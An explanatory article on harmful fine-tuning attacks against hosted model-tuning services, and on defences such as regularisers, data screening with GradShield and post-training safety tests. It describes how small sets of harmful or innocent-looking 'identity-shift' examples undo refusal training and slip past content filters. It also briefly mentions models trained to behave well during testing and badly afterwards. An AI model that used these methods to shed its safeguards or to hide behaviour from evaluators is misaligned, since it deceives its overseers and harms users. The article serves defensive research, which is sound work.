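# Harmful fine-tuning attacks on hosted language models, and defences that regularise the training update

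## How a hosted fine-tuning service trains a model on customer data

In fine-tuning-as-a-service, a company that hosts a language model trains it further on data that a customer uploads, then usually runs the customised model for that customer on its own servers. A retailer might want a model that answers in its house style, and a software firm might want one that turns plain-language questions into database queries. The customer needs no machine-learning staff or hardware, and can adapt proprietary models whose weights the provider never releases. However, a few harmful examples in the upload can undo the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. Many proposed defences restrict how the customer's data can change the model.

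The customer first provides a file of training examples. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* requires at least 10 examples, one per line, each containing a prompt and the desired answer, and suggests starting with 50. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500. The customer then picks a base model, can adjust a few settings, and minutes or hours later receives the name of a new model to send requests to.

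Research papers on harmful fine-tuning tend to use OpenAI's fine-tuning service as their example, but OpenAI is closing it. OpenAI stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers on May 7, 2026, and its remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Models they have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models. Google still offers its fine-tuning service.

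### The two stages

The provider begins with a pretrained model, which has learned to continue text by training on a very large corpus and has no particular tendency to refuse requests. In the alignment stage, the provider trains it to refuse harmful requests, which produces the aligned model. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes two usual ways to do this: supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of the right answer, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains it towards answers that people prefer.

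In the customer stage, the provider trains the aligned model further on the customer's file. A provider with a thousand customers therefore runs the alignment stage once and the customer stage a thousand times, starting from the same aligned model each time. This difference in how often the stages run largely explains which defences are affordable.

*Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) gives samples of the data at each stage. The alignment data pair a question about making a bomb with an apology and a refusal. The customer's data might pair maths problems with worked solutions. Both consist of prompts and answers, so the provider can use the same training procedure for both.

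### From the loss to the weight step

That procedure is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the part of the answer written so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. SFT raises the probability of the tokens in the example answer. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ made of $L$ tokens, the loss is

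$$\ell_\theta(x,y) = -\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x, y_{<l})$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the model's weights, $\pi_\theta$ for the probabilities it produces, and $y_{<l}$ for the answer tokens before position $l$. This is the cross-entropy loss. It is large when the model finds the example answer improbable and zero when the model is certain of every token in it.

The loss on a token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. Raising $p$ from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the loss from 2.30 to 0.69, but raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the loss much less, to 0.11. Training also pushes harder on the correct token when the model gives it a low probability. The model computes a raw score for each token before it converts scores into probabilities, and the slope of the loss with respect to the correct token's score has size $1-p$, which is 0.9 when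 $p$ is 0.1 and 0.5 when $p$ is 0.5.

The loss usually sums over the answer only, as in *TRACE* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026). Raschka points out that the model still receives the question as input, but training does not teach it to write the question. The same dangerous question can therefore appear in both stages, with a refusal in one and a compliant answer in the other. The loss has no term that distinguishes the two, so training raises the probability of whichever answer the file contains.

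To turn the loss into a change of weights, the training program computes the gradient, a vector with one entry per weight that shows how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. Moving the weights a small distance against the gradient lowers the loss. The program does this for a small group of examples at a time, called a batch, and averages their gradients:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \nabla \ell_{\theta_t}(x_i, y_i)$$

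Here $B$ is the number of examples in the batch and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which scales the step. Nguyen and colleagues also divide by the length of the answers. Most real runs use an optimiser such as AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight using the history of its gradients, but the principle is the same. As Nguyen and colleagues stress, standard SFT does not distinguish between examples at this point, so every gradient in the batch goes into the average.

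One full pass through the dataset is an epoch. OpenAI's sample job uses a batch size of 1 and 10 epochs. With those settings and the company's minimum of 10 examples, training updates the weights 100 times. Research experiments often involve more training. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues ran 20 epochs over 1,000 customer examples with a learning rate of 0.00001, a hundredth of the rate they had used for alignment. They chose the lower rate because the model still learned the customer's task and lost less of its safety. Commercial services let the customer choose the number of epochs, but they offer a multiplier on the provider's recommended learning rate instead of letting the customer set the rate directly. Google Cloud suggests raising the multiplier to converge faster and lowering it to avoid overfitting, where the model memorises the examples and gets worse on anything else.

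### LoRA, and why a service wants it

If the service updates every weight, it must store a separate copy of the whole model for each customer. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives GPT-3 as an example. A stored copy of its 175 billion weights takes 350 GB, so a hundred customised models would take 35 TB.

Their alternative, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights frozen and learns a small correction to them. A layer of the network multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. LoRA replaces that matrix with

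$$W = W_0 + BA$$

where $B$ is a $d \times r$ matrix, $A$ is an $r \times k$ matrix (neither has anything to do with the batch size above), and the rank $r$ is small. Only $A$ and $B$ receive gradient updates. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers, whereas at rank 8 the two small matrices hold 65,536 between them, or 1/256 as many. $B$ starts at zero, so before the first step the customer's model is exactly the aligned model. The price is that the correction $BA$ can have a rank of at most $r$, which limits the kinds of change it can make to the layer.

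Hu and colleagues cut the file stored for each task from 350 GB to 35 MB on GPT-3, using rank 4 and corrections to only two kinds of matrix. A hundred customised models then take up 354 GB, nearly all of it for the shared base model. Memory use during training fell from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, because the optimiser no longer stores records for the frozen weights.

For a company with many customers, the sharing probably matters more than the speed. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* notes that one server can hold many customers' small matrices in memory and answer requests for all of them in the same batch. The company says it uses LoRA for its own training service, Tinker, because several training runs can share one pool of computers, which lowers costs. Google's settings page has an "adapter size" field, which controls how many trainable weights the correction gets.

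Sources disagree somewhat about whether LoRA reduces quality. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that models trained with it often give worse output than fully fine-tuned ones. Thinking Machines Lab tested ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and found no gap for supervised training on small and medium datasets, provided that the corrections cover all the layers and the learning rate is right (about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning). LoRA did worse when the dataset exceeded the capacity of the small matrices, and in some settings with large batches. The company has a commercial interest in this result, but a typical customer file of a few hundred examples is well within the range where it found no gap.

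Even the small correction that LoRA trains can do harm. Huang and colleagues used LoRA in the experiments where harmful customer data broke the model's refusals. Some researchers still prefer to test defences on full fine-tuning. Li and colleagues do so because, they argue, it can shift the weights further and spread the changes more widely. Results from the two set-ups are not directly comparable.

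### Regularisers and KL divergence

SFT as described has a single aim, a low loss on the customer's examples. A regulariser adds a second consideration. In its general form the training program minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda \, R(\theta)$$

where $R$ is a penalty that grows when the model changes in some unwanted way, and the penalty strength $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. $R$ might be the squared distance between the current weights and the aligned model's weights, for example.

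Suppose training could end at either of two models. Model A has a task loss of 0.50 and a penalty of 2.0, and model B has a task loss of 0.60 and a penalty of 0.5. Training minimises the task loss plus $\lambda$ times the penalty. With $\lambda = 0.01$ the totals are 0.52 for A and 0.605 for B, so training favours A. With $\lambda = 0.1$ they are 0.70 and 0.65, so training favours B, which fits the customer's data slightly worse but has moved less. At $\lambda = 0$ the regulariser has no effect, and at a very large $\lambda$ the customer's data hardly affect the model, so the run isn't worth paying for.

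At each weight step, the program adds the penalty's gradient, $\lambda \nabla R$, to the gradient of the task loss. The penalty strength, $\lambda$, can change during training. Nguyen and colleagues use a regulariser in the alignment stage and recompute $\lambda$ at every step, so that it drops to zero whenever the ordinary alignment gradient already reduces the penalised quantity enough. Other regularisers have no penalty term and act directly on the update, for instance by deleting part of it.

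Customers of commercial services may know penalty strength as beta, a setting that OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* lists for direct preference optimisation. This method, which OpenAI also offers, trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. A higher beta penalises the model more heavily during training for departing from a fixed reference model.

A penalty on weights is easy to compute, but what a provider cares about is behaviour, and a small change in weights can produce a large change in answers. Many regularisers therefore compare the two models' output probabilities, most often with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another:

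$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_i P(i) \log \frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

Take a harmful prompt with two possible outcomes. The aligned model, $P$, refuses with probability 0.9 and complies with probability 0.1. After the customer's run the new model, $Q$, does each with probability 0.5. The divergence is

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368$$

If the new model had kept the probabilities at 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence would be zero. If it had swapped them, so that it complied nine times in ten, the divergence would be 1.76. Exchanging $P$ and $Q$ in the first example changes the result from 0.368 to 0.511, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, and a paper has to specify which order it uses.

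In a real language model the outcomes are all the tokens in the vocabulary, and the program averages over positions and prompts. The penalty directly constrains behaviour only on the prompts chosen for it. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, use two KL terms on different prompts to score candidate safety examples for repairing a damaged model. One term keeps the repaired model close to the aligned model on harmful prompts, and the other keeps it close to the customer's model on the customer's task.

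### Why not repeat the safety training afterwards?

A simpler plan would leave the customer's run alone and repeat the alignment stage afterwards. Huang and colleagues give two reasons why providers do not usually consider this. Alignment datasets tend to be large, and the provider would have to pay to train on the whole dataset after every customer request. The extra training may also damage the model's performance on the customer's task.

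Cost is now a weaker argument against repairing a model's safety after fine-tuning, at least when the repair is short. Zhang and colleagues claim that one well-chosen example is enough to restore safety. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on a database-query task, after which it complied with 15.4% of harmful test prompts, up from zero. They then trained it for ten epochs on a single question about bypassing security checks, paired with a two-sentence refusal. Compliance returned to zero, the task score stayed at 99.4, and the repair took one or two minutes of GPU time. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly reports that 10 safety examples reversed the damage from training on 100 harmless examples, and that 50 were enough after training on 5,000.

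Zhang and colleagues go further and say that their repair works however many harmful examples the customer used. Li and colleagues retested it, with much more mixed results. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three purely harmful datasets, applied the one-example repair, and measured the share of safe responses to harmful test prompts. It was 100% after training on 100 examples, 67% after 500, and 13% after 1,000. The model trained on 1,000 examples had scored 11% before the repair. On Qwen3.5-9B the figures after repair were 36%, 53% and 2%. Li and colleagues were promoting a rival method. Their datasets also differed in content as well as size, so the decline on Llama may not be due to the number of examples alone. But a provider would still have to check the repair on each customer's model, because it restored one model completely and left another almost unchanged. The second of Huang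 and colleagues' reasons also applies to making the repair stronger. Li and colleagues find that methods which add a safety correction to the finished weights either leave harmful behaviour in place or, at higher strength, start to damage performance on the customer's task.

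## Defining the attack: what the customer and the provider each control

To judge a defence, a provider needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, what the attacker can do, and what the defender can do in response. Huang and colleagues give one for hosted fine-tuning. The customer uploads a dataset $D$, in which a share $p$ of the examples are harmful and the rest are ordinary examples of the customer's task:

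$$D = D_{\text{harmful}} \cup D_{\text{task}}, \qquad |D_{\text{harmful}}| = p\,|D|$$

A harmful example pairs a dangerous request with an answer that complies. The harmful ratio $p$ is the fraction of examples in the file that are harmful, so a file of 1,000 examples with $p = 0.1$ contains 100 harmful ones. An attack can also work with $p = 0$, because harmless data can weaken refusals too.

In this threat model, the customer controls only the contents of the file. The provider controls the training algorithm and all its settings, and may filter or alter the data. It also aligns the model before fine-tuning and decides afterwards whether to deploy the result. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly the same arrangement. The attacker in that paper cannot see the weights or change the model's architecture, the loss function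 or the optimisation.

The attacker wants a model that answers harmful requests, while the provider wants what Huang and colleagues call resistance and stability. Resistance means the model remains safe after enough training steps to learn the customer's task, and stability means it does the task about as well as it would have without the defence. A provider could get perfect resistance by ignoring the customer's data, so a resistance result is of little use without a stability result.

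The harmful ratio $p$ alone doesn't determine the strength of an attack. With 1,000 examples, $p = 0.1$ and 10 epochs, the model trains on a harmful example 1,000 times. With 10 examples, all harmful, and 5 epochs, it trains on one only 50 times, though no ordinary examples dilute the harmful ones. Comparing two experiments therefore requires the size of the file and the number of epochs as well as $p$.

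### What the provider is assumed to have

Defence papers generally assume that the provider holds two datasets of its own. One pairs harmful questions with refusals, and the provider can use it to train the model to keep refusing. The other pairs harmful questions with harmful answers, and the provider can use it to find which weight changes make the model comply.

Huang and colleagues insist that the provider's harmful examples must differ from the attacker's, because testing a defence against an attack the defender already knows proves nothing. But different examples can still be very similar, and in their demonstration the refusals used for alignment and the harmful examples used for the attack both come from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. A real attacker might ask about other subjects, or in another style or language, so experiments that draw both sides' data from one source probably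 overstate how well the defence works.

### Deliberate attacks, contaminated data and harmless data

The same threat model covers three different kinds of customer, one of which is a deliberate attacker who plants harmful examples. Huang and colleagues suggest that the attacker's motive is to frame the provider. The attacker trains a harmful model, sends it harmful prompts and collects the answers. Because these come from the provider's servers, the provider cannot easily deny liability. A simpler motive would be to get a capable proprietary model to help with something it normally refuses. This attacker can also react to the defence by trying another file if the provider rejects the first.

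A careless customer uploads harmful examples by accident. A company might train on its own chat logs when it hasn't checked them, or can't check them, for abusive exchanges. Huang and colleagues consider this the more common case. This customer isn't trying to evade the provider's checks, and would presumably be glad if the provider removed the harmful examples.

The remaining customer has done nothing wrong. The file contains only harmless examples, so $p = 0$, but fine-tuning on it still makes the model more willing to answer harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues measured this on three models with two datasets, one of about 7,500 maths problems and one of more than 60,000 database queries. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of harmful test prompts the model complies with, and includes a run on 100 harmful examples for comparison.

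| Model | Before training | Maths, 20 epochs | Database queries, 20 epochs | 100 harmful examples, 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5% | 14.5% | 45.0% | 95.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 23.6% | 42.0% | 62.4% | 98.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1% | 31.6% | 52.8% | 98.8% |

Harmless data did much less damage than harmful data, even though there was far more of it, but a provider would not want to host a model that complies with 45% of harmful requests. The database queries did more damage than the maths problems, perhaps because of the kind of task, or just because there were around ten times as many of them.

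Harmless data does not always have this effect. Huang and colleagues trained a model on SST2, a dataset of film-review sentences labelled as positive or negative, and its harmfulness hardly changed. Some harmless examples also seem to do far more damage than others. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites Guan and colleagues (2025), who weakened a model's safety with as few as 100 examples selected from benign datasets. A deliberate attacker could therefore upload a file with no harmful content, which makes malicious customers harder to distinguish from innocent ones.

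### The discovery in 2023, and newer models

Several groups discovered the problem at around the same time. The best-known demonstration is *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi et al., 2023), which used OpenAI's commercial service to train GPT-3.5 on 10 harmful examples for 5 epochs. Zhang and colleagues recount that this was enough to compromise the model and cost less than $0.20. OpenAI's minimum file size is also 10 examples, so a provider could not have prevented the attack by requiring slightly more data. Zhan and colleagues soon removed GPT-4's protections by fine-tuning as well.

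Models released since then are still vulnerable. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, propose a defence that tightens a penalty when the training data look risky. As a baseline, they trained five models with 3 to 8 billion weights each on 300 harmful examples for 20 epochs, using ordinary SFT.

| Model | ASR before | ASR after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 1.4% | 97.3% |
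| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.3% | 96.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 5.0% | 96.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 4.1% | 96.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 8.7% | 96.9% |

The five models come from three companies and differed somewhat in safety before the attack, but they ended within about one percentage point of each other. The attack presented harmful examples 6,000 times during training, compared with 50 in the attack on GPT-3.5. This was more than it needed, since Zhang and colleagues passed 95% on similar models with 500 presentations.

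The 97% figure probably overstates how widely the damage spreads, because both the training examples and the test prompts come from HEx-PHI, a collection of harmful instructions. Goel and colleagues also tested the damaged models on other collections, using a separate harmful score that runs from 0 to 1. The average was 0.83 on HEx-PHI and 0.85 on HarmBench, but only 0.41 on BeaverTails and 0.31 on PROBE-Bench. The models had clearly learned something more general than the answers in the training file, but some kinds of harmful prompt elicited much less harm than others. All five are small models from 2024 with public weights, so the experiment doesn't directly measure the effect on the larger proprietary models that most hosted services sell.

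A customer may not notice that fine-tuning has made a model harmful, because the usual sign of bad training data, poor performance on the task, can be missing. When Huang and colleagues mixed increasing shares of harmful examples into the film-review data, the model became steadily more harmful, but its accuracy on the reviews barely changed.

### When the attacker has the weights

Also in 2023, *Shadow Alignment* (Yang et al.) showed that 100 harmful examples could undo the safety training of open-weight models. The examples resemble those in an attack on a hosted service, but the attacker has much more control. Someone who has downloaded a model chooses the data, the algorithm, the learning rate and the number of steps. No provider screens the data or tests the resulting model, and the attacker can repeat the attack until it works.

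Most of the defences available to a hosted service don't work against an attacker who trains the model at home. A provider can add a penalty to the training loss because it runs the training program, but an attacker at home can leave the penalty out. Only a change made to the weights before release can still have an effect, and it has to survive any training procedure the attacker tries. Goel and colleagues mention malicious users who fine-tune publicly available models as part of the problem, but their defence works during training, so it would help a well-meaning user who chose to switch it on but would not stop a malicious one.

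The distinction is less clear commercially, because hosted services also tune models with public weights. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* covers models such as Llama 3.1, and Microsoft has offered tuning of Ministral-3B and Qwen3 32B. If the provider blocks a harmful job on one of these, the customer can download the same model and train it elsewhere. Blocking the job still keeps the harmful model off the provider's servers, which matters for its liability, but the provider can prevent the customer from making it elsewhere only if the original model is proprietary.

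### Who offers the service in late 2026, and what customers can set

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. On July 2, 2026, it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. GPT-4.1, one of the models customers can still tune, shuts down on January 14, 2027, along with its fine-tuned versions.

Other large companies still offer fine-tuning. Microsoft sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through its Foundry platform. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, a Microsoft employee posting as davevoutila (2026) said that current customers could keep training both models, and that hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens through their tuned versions. In April, Microsoft (2026) opened training of another OpenAI model, o4-mini, in more than 13 of its regions. Google Cloud offers tuning of its Gemini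 models and uses Gemini 3.5 Flash as the example in its instructions. According to Tessl, a software vendor, enterprise customers can also tune Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock.

The commercial services give customers some control over the training settings, although Huang and colleagues assume they have none. OpenAI's customers can change the number of epochs, the learning rate multiplier and the batch size, although OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* recommends starting with the defaults. Customers of Thinking Machines' Tinker can set the learning rate itself, and the company's *Supervised Learning Hyperparameters* gives them a formula for choosing it.

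The number of epochs matters a good deal for safety. In the database-query experiment by Zhang and colleagues, Llama's ASR was 28.5% after 5 epochs, 36.4% after 10 and 45.0% after 20. A defence tested only at 5 epochs may therefore face a much harder case if a customer trains for more. The provider could cap the number of epochs, but some customers have good reason to train for longer.

OpenAI's customers can also change the loss function, by choosing between supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues assume they cannot. With direct preference optimisation, the customer also sets beta, the penalty strength, so a provider that relied on that penalty for safety would let the attacker choose its strength.

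OpenAI accepts a previously fine-tuned model as the starting point for a new job, so a customer can spread training over several files. The harmful ratio describes only one file, so it would miss the accumulated effect. A penalty that keeps the new model close to its starting point would also miss it, unless the provider always measured the distance from the original aligned model.

The customer cannot edit the weights, replace the optimiser or remove a regulariser that the provider has built in. The threat model describes a hosted service well as long as the provider treats the settings customers can adjust as part of the attack and tests its defence across the full range of values it allows.

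### Screening the uploaded data

The obvious defence is to remove harmful examples before training. Microsoft does something similar. It checks the data automatically and fails the job if it finds too much harmful content. Providers accept datasets so large that reading them by hand would be impractical. Google Cloud allows up to 10 million text examples in one dataset, so even if only 0.01% were harmful, there would be 1,000 harmful examples.

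Hu and colleagues tested two existing content filters on a mixture of 1,000 examples of dialogue summaries and 100 openly harmful questions and answers, which they used to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Without a filter, the attack success rate was 98%. OpenAI's moderation tool reduced it only to 75%, while Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, reduced it to 7%. An attack needs very little harmful data, which helps explain the moderation tool's poor result. A filter that catches 90 of 100 harmful examples leaves 10, which is as many as Qi and colleagues used, although they did not mix theirs with harmless examples.

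Llama Guard lost most of its advantage when the damaging examples looked innocent. Hu and colleagues repeated the test with 100 "identity-shift" examples, which weaken refusals without containing openly harmful content. The average ASR over five runs was 75% without a filter, 53% with Llama Guard and 29% with the moderation tool. Content filters detect harmful text, and these examples contain little of it. The same problem arises with ordinary database queries, which contain none. A determined attacker can also disguise harmful data so that it passes inspection.

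These examples also show that the harmful ratio depends on what counts as harmful. The identity-shift file has $p = 0$ when judged by its text, but about 9% of it is harmful when judged by its effect on the model.

Filters also block legitimate training data. In a Microsoft support forum post, *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, Ayala (2025) described a job that failed because the check had flagged violent content in the data. Her organisation was building a classifier and said it needed those examples. Training on violent passages with correct labels may not weaken a model's refusals, but a filter that looks only for violent content would treat them the same as examples that teach the model to help with violence. A stricter filter would block more customers like her.

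### GradShield: filtering by effect on the model

GradShield, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, makes the strongest case for screening, because it judges each example by what it does to the model. Ideally, one would train the model twice, with and without a given example $x$, and compare the safety of the results:

$$\text{score}^*(x) = \text{Safety}(\text{trained without } x) - \text{Safety}(\text{trained with } x)$$

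A high score means that the example makes the model less safe. For a file of 1,000 examples this would take at least 1,001 training runs, so Hu and colleagues estimate the score from gradients instead. Let $\nabla L(x)$ be the gradient of the training loss on the example, and $\nabla S$ the gradient of a measure of safety. Leaving aside the optimiser's rescaling of the step, the estimate is their dot product:

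$$\text{score}(x) = \nabla L(x) \cdot \nabla S$$

Training moves the weights against $\nabla L(x)$, so a step lowers safety if $\nabla L(x)$ and $\nabla S$ point in similar directions. In a toy model with two weights, if $\nabla L(x) = (2, 1)$ and $\nabla S = (3, -1)$, the dot product is $6 - 1 = 5$, and a small step with learning rate $\eta$ reduces the safety measure by about $5\eta$. An example with $\nabla L(x) = (-1, 2)$ has a dot product of $-5$, so training on it raises the safety measure by about $5\eta$. Hu and colleagues prove that the dot product, averaged over training and multiplied by the learning rate, approximates the ideal score when the learning rate is small. In practice they compute it only once, on the model before training.

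They also need a measure of safety that has a gradient, which the ASR doesn't. They use the model's raw score for "I" minus its raw score for "Sure" as the first token of its answer to a harmful prompt, because refusals tend to begin with "I", as in "I cannot", and compliant answers with "Sure". The score for "Sure" rose even when they trained on harmful answers that began "I can help", which suggests the measure is less crude than it seems. One harmful prompt was enough to calculate useful scores for the whole file.

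The provider first trains the model on the complete file as usual and tests the result for safety. If the model passes, the provider releases it without filtering any examples. If it fails, the program scores every example and looks for a group with unusually high scores. It removes that group, trains the aligned model again on the rest, and tests both safety and performance on the task. If the model is still unsafe, the program removes more examples, and if the model has become bad at the task, the program puts some back. After a fixed number of attempts, it rejects the job.

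In the test with 100 openly harmful examples, GradShield brought the ASR down from 98% to 1%, and in the identity-shift test from 75% to 1%. The model summarised dialogues as well as it did without a defence. With four other tasks in place of the summaries, the ASR was between 0% and 5%, whereas OpenAI's moderation tool left it between 52% and 98%. Results on three other models were equally good. GradShield struggled only when harmful examples made up much of the file:

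| Harmful ratio | ASR without defence | ASR after one round of filtering | ASR after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 1% | not needed |
| 30% | 98% | 2% | not needed |
| 50% | 98% | 26% | 1% |
| 70% | 99% | 45% | 0% |
| 90% | 97% | 95% | 25% |

The last row contradicts the abstract's claim that GradShield keeps the ASR consistently below 6%. This is not a serious practical weakness, because a provider could reasonably reject such a file. The lower ratios are more relevant to a careless customer, who ends up with a working model instead of a rejected job.

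Hu and colleagues put the overhead of scoring at 25% for a four-epoch job, since scoring takes about as long as one epoch. But a contaminated job also needs a second training run of nearly four epochs, which brings the total to more than twice the original time. A job that passes the first safety test takes almost no extra time, and that figure matters most if most customers are harmless.

A more basic limitation is that GradShield filters the training data only after a model has failed the safety test. Hu and colleagues assume that the test is reliable, and exclude attacks that train a model to behave well during testing and badly later. This assumption is reasonable for a careless customer, but it leaves out the difficult part of defending against a skilled attacker. A model that passes the test goes straight to the customer with all the harmful examples still in its training data.

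### Testing the finished model

Some providers already run a test of this kind. OpenAI assesses each fine-tuned model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm instructions and advice on illicit acts, and blocks deployment if the model falls below the pass threshold in any category. Microsoft also evaluates the finished model automatically and refuses to deploy it if the rate of harmful output is too high. Both companies tell the customer which categories failed. Google Cloud offers an optional evaluation after tuning, in which the customer chooses the metrics, such as fluency.

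Testing the model avoids the main weakness of content filters because it can detect damage whether it came from harmful examples, innocent-looking ones or database queries. But a test covers only the prompts in it, so a model will pass if the attacker can hide its harmful behaviour on those prompts. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) proposed a broader audit for this reason. They had an AI agent examine the training data and the model before and after training, then give each job a risk score.

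The tests can also go wrong for honest customers. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a model had failed the safety check, although an earlier model trained on the same data with the same settings had passed. The data was about planning data analysis. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from recurring. One forum post is weak evidence of how often this happens, but a customer in this position cannot tell whether the model or the test has changed.

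When a model correctly fails the safety evaluation, the customer has to repair it. Microsoft asks the customer to review the training data and resubmit the job, while OpenAI suggests adding examples aimed at the failed categories. Reviewing the data helps a customer who uploaded abusive chat logs by accident, but not one whose file contains only database queries, because that file has nothing harmful to remove. For that customer, the provider has to change how the model learns from the data.

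## Measuring lost safety and retained usefulness

A provider that changes how its models learn has to check that they stay safe and still learn the customer's task. Huang and colleagues measure resistance with a harmful score and stability with fine-tuning accuracy. Both numbers depend heavily on the details of the test, such as who or what judges the answers and how the experimenter ran the attack.

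### Judging the answers

The experimenter sends the fine-tuned model a set of unseen harmful prompts. A moderation model, a classifier trained to recognise harmful text, checks each answer. The harmful score (HS) is the percentage of answers it flags, so 167 flagged answers out of 699 give an HS of 23.9.

The moderation model makes mistakes. Huang and colleagues tested the one released with BeaverTails, which many of these papers use, and it missed 7.71% of harmful examples and wrongly flagged 3.64% of harmless ones. Suppose a quarter of a model's answers are harmful. With those error rates, the expected HS is

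$$0.25 \times 92.29 + 0.75 \times 3.64 = 25.8$$

so the errors nearly cancel. If only 1% of the answers are harmful, the same calculation gives 4.5, more than four times the true figure. Models that refuse almost everything often score below 2, so the classifier presumably makes fewer mistakes on plain refusals than on the harmless examples in that test. Even so, small differences between low scores mean little. With 699 prompts, 0.3 points is two answers.

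The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful prompts the model complies with. The judge may be a classifier, a large model such as GPT-4, or a simple program that searches for refusal phrases like "I cannot". According to Huang and colleagues, papers use ASR and several other names for much the same thing, so a reader has to check the judge as well as the name. In principle, HS depends on whether the text is harmful, and ASR on whether the model did what the prompt asked. An abusive answer that gives no help raises HS but shouldn't count towards ASR.

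Whether an answer counts as harmful can depend on the judge. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a fine-tuned model was asked how to insult someone's appearance. It began by calling such insults hurtful, then suggested some. The moderation model flagged this answer, but a program that looked for disapproval in the first sentence would probably have counted it as a refusal.

StrongREJECT grades each answer from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare attacks on models with public weights. After attacks, instruction-tuned Llama 3 models scored higher than the versions without instruction tuning, although both refused about equally often. The instruction-tuned models seem simply to have given better answers to harmful questions, a difference that a count of refusals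 would have missed. However, an average score of 0.5 could mean that a model answers half the prompts perfectly or all of them badly.

Fine-tuning accuracy (FA) is the model's score on the customer's own task. For classification, a program checks whether the model's answer matches the correct label, and for maths it checks only the final number. AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, is open-ended, so GPT-4 compares the model's answer with a reference answer, and FA is the percentage of comparisons the model wins.

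FA measures performance only on the customer's task, so Hossain and colleagues also test models on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning. They found that one defence had cut a model's score from about 45% to 18% before any attack. Attacks can also lower the score. When they chose training settings only to maximise StrongREJECT, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 59% to 18%. That model complied with harmful requests but may not have been capable enough to give much real help. Their main results include only attacks that reduce the MMLU-Pro score by at most a tenth of its original value.

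### The usual experiment

Many defence papers run similar experiments on models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Nguyen and colleagues began with Llama-2-7B, a Meta model without safety training, and aligned it by training it for 20 epochs on 4,972 harmful prompts paired with refusals.

Other researchers don't align the model themselves but use one that its developer has already aligned, such as Llama-2-7B-chat. Huang and colleagues warn that a defence might then work only because of something unknown in the developer's procedure. But aligning a model oneself with a few thousand refusals gives it much less safety training than a commercial model receives, so the resulting model may not represent what a real provider would be protecting.

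Nguyen and colleagues imitated the customer's file by mixing harmful questions and answers from BeaverTails with examples of an ordinary task, for 1,000 examples per file. The ordinary examples were film reviews from SST-2, news articles from AGNEWS to be sorted into four categories, or school maths problems from GSM8K. The team trained the model on each file for 20 epochs with LoRA in batches of 16, or about 1,250 weight updates.

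They then asked the finished model 699 harmful questions from 14 categories and measured HS with the BeaverTails moderation model. They measured FA on 872 film reviews, 1,000 news articles or 1,000 maths problems. They repeated each run with three random seeds, which vary choices such as the order of the examples, and averaged the results. They ran AlpacaEval only once, to save money on GPT-4.

### What happens without a defence

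The next table shows what ordinary supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K did to Llama-2-7B in that experiment.

| Harmful ratio | Harmful examples | HS | FA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 2.05 | 12.23 |
| 5% | 50 | 10.68 | 11.83 |
| 10% | 100 | 15.59 | 11.43 |
| 15% | 150 | 19.06 | 10.90 |
| 20% | 200 | 23.94 | 10.90 |
| 25% | 250 | 27.85 | 10.53 |

The first 50 harmful examples raised HS by 8.6 points, and each further 50 raised it by between 3 and 5 points. When 25% of the fine-tuning file was harmful, the model gave about 195 flagged answers to the 699 questions, compared with about 14 when the file was clean.

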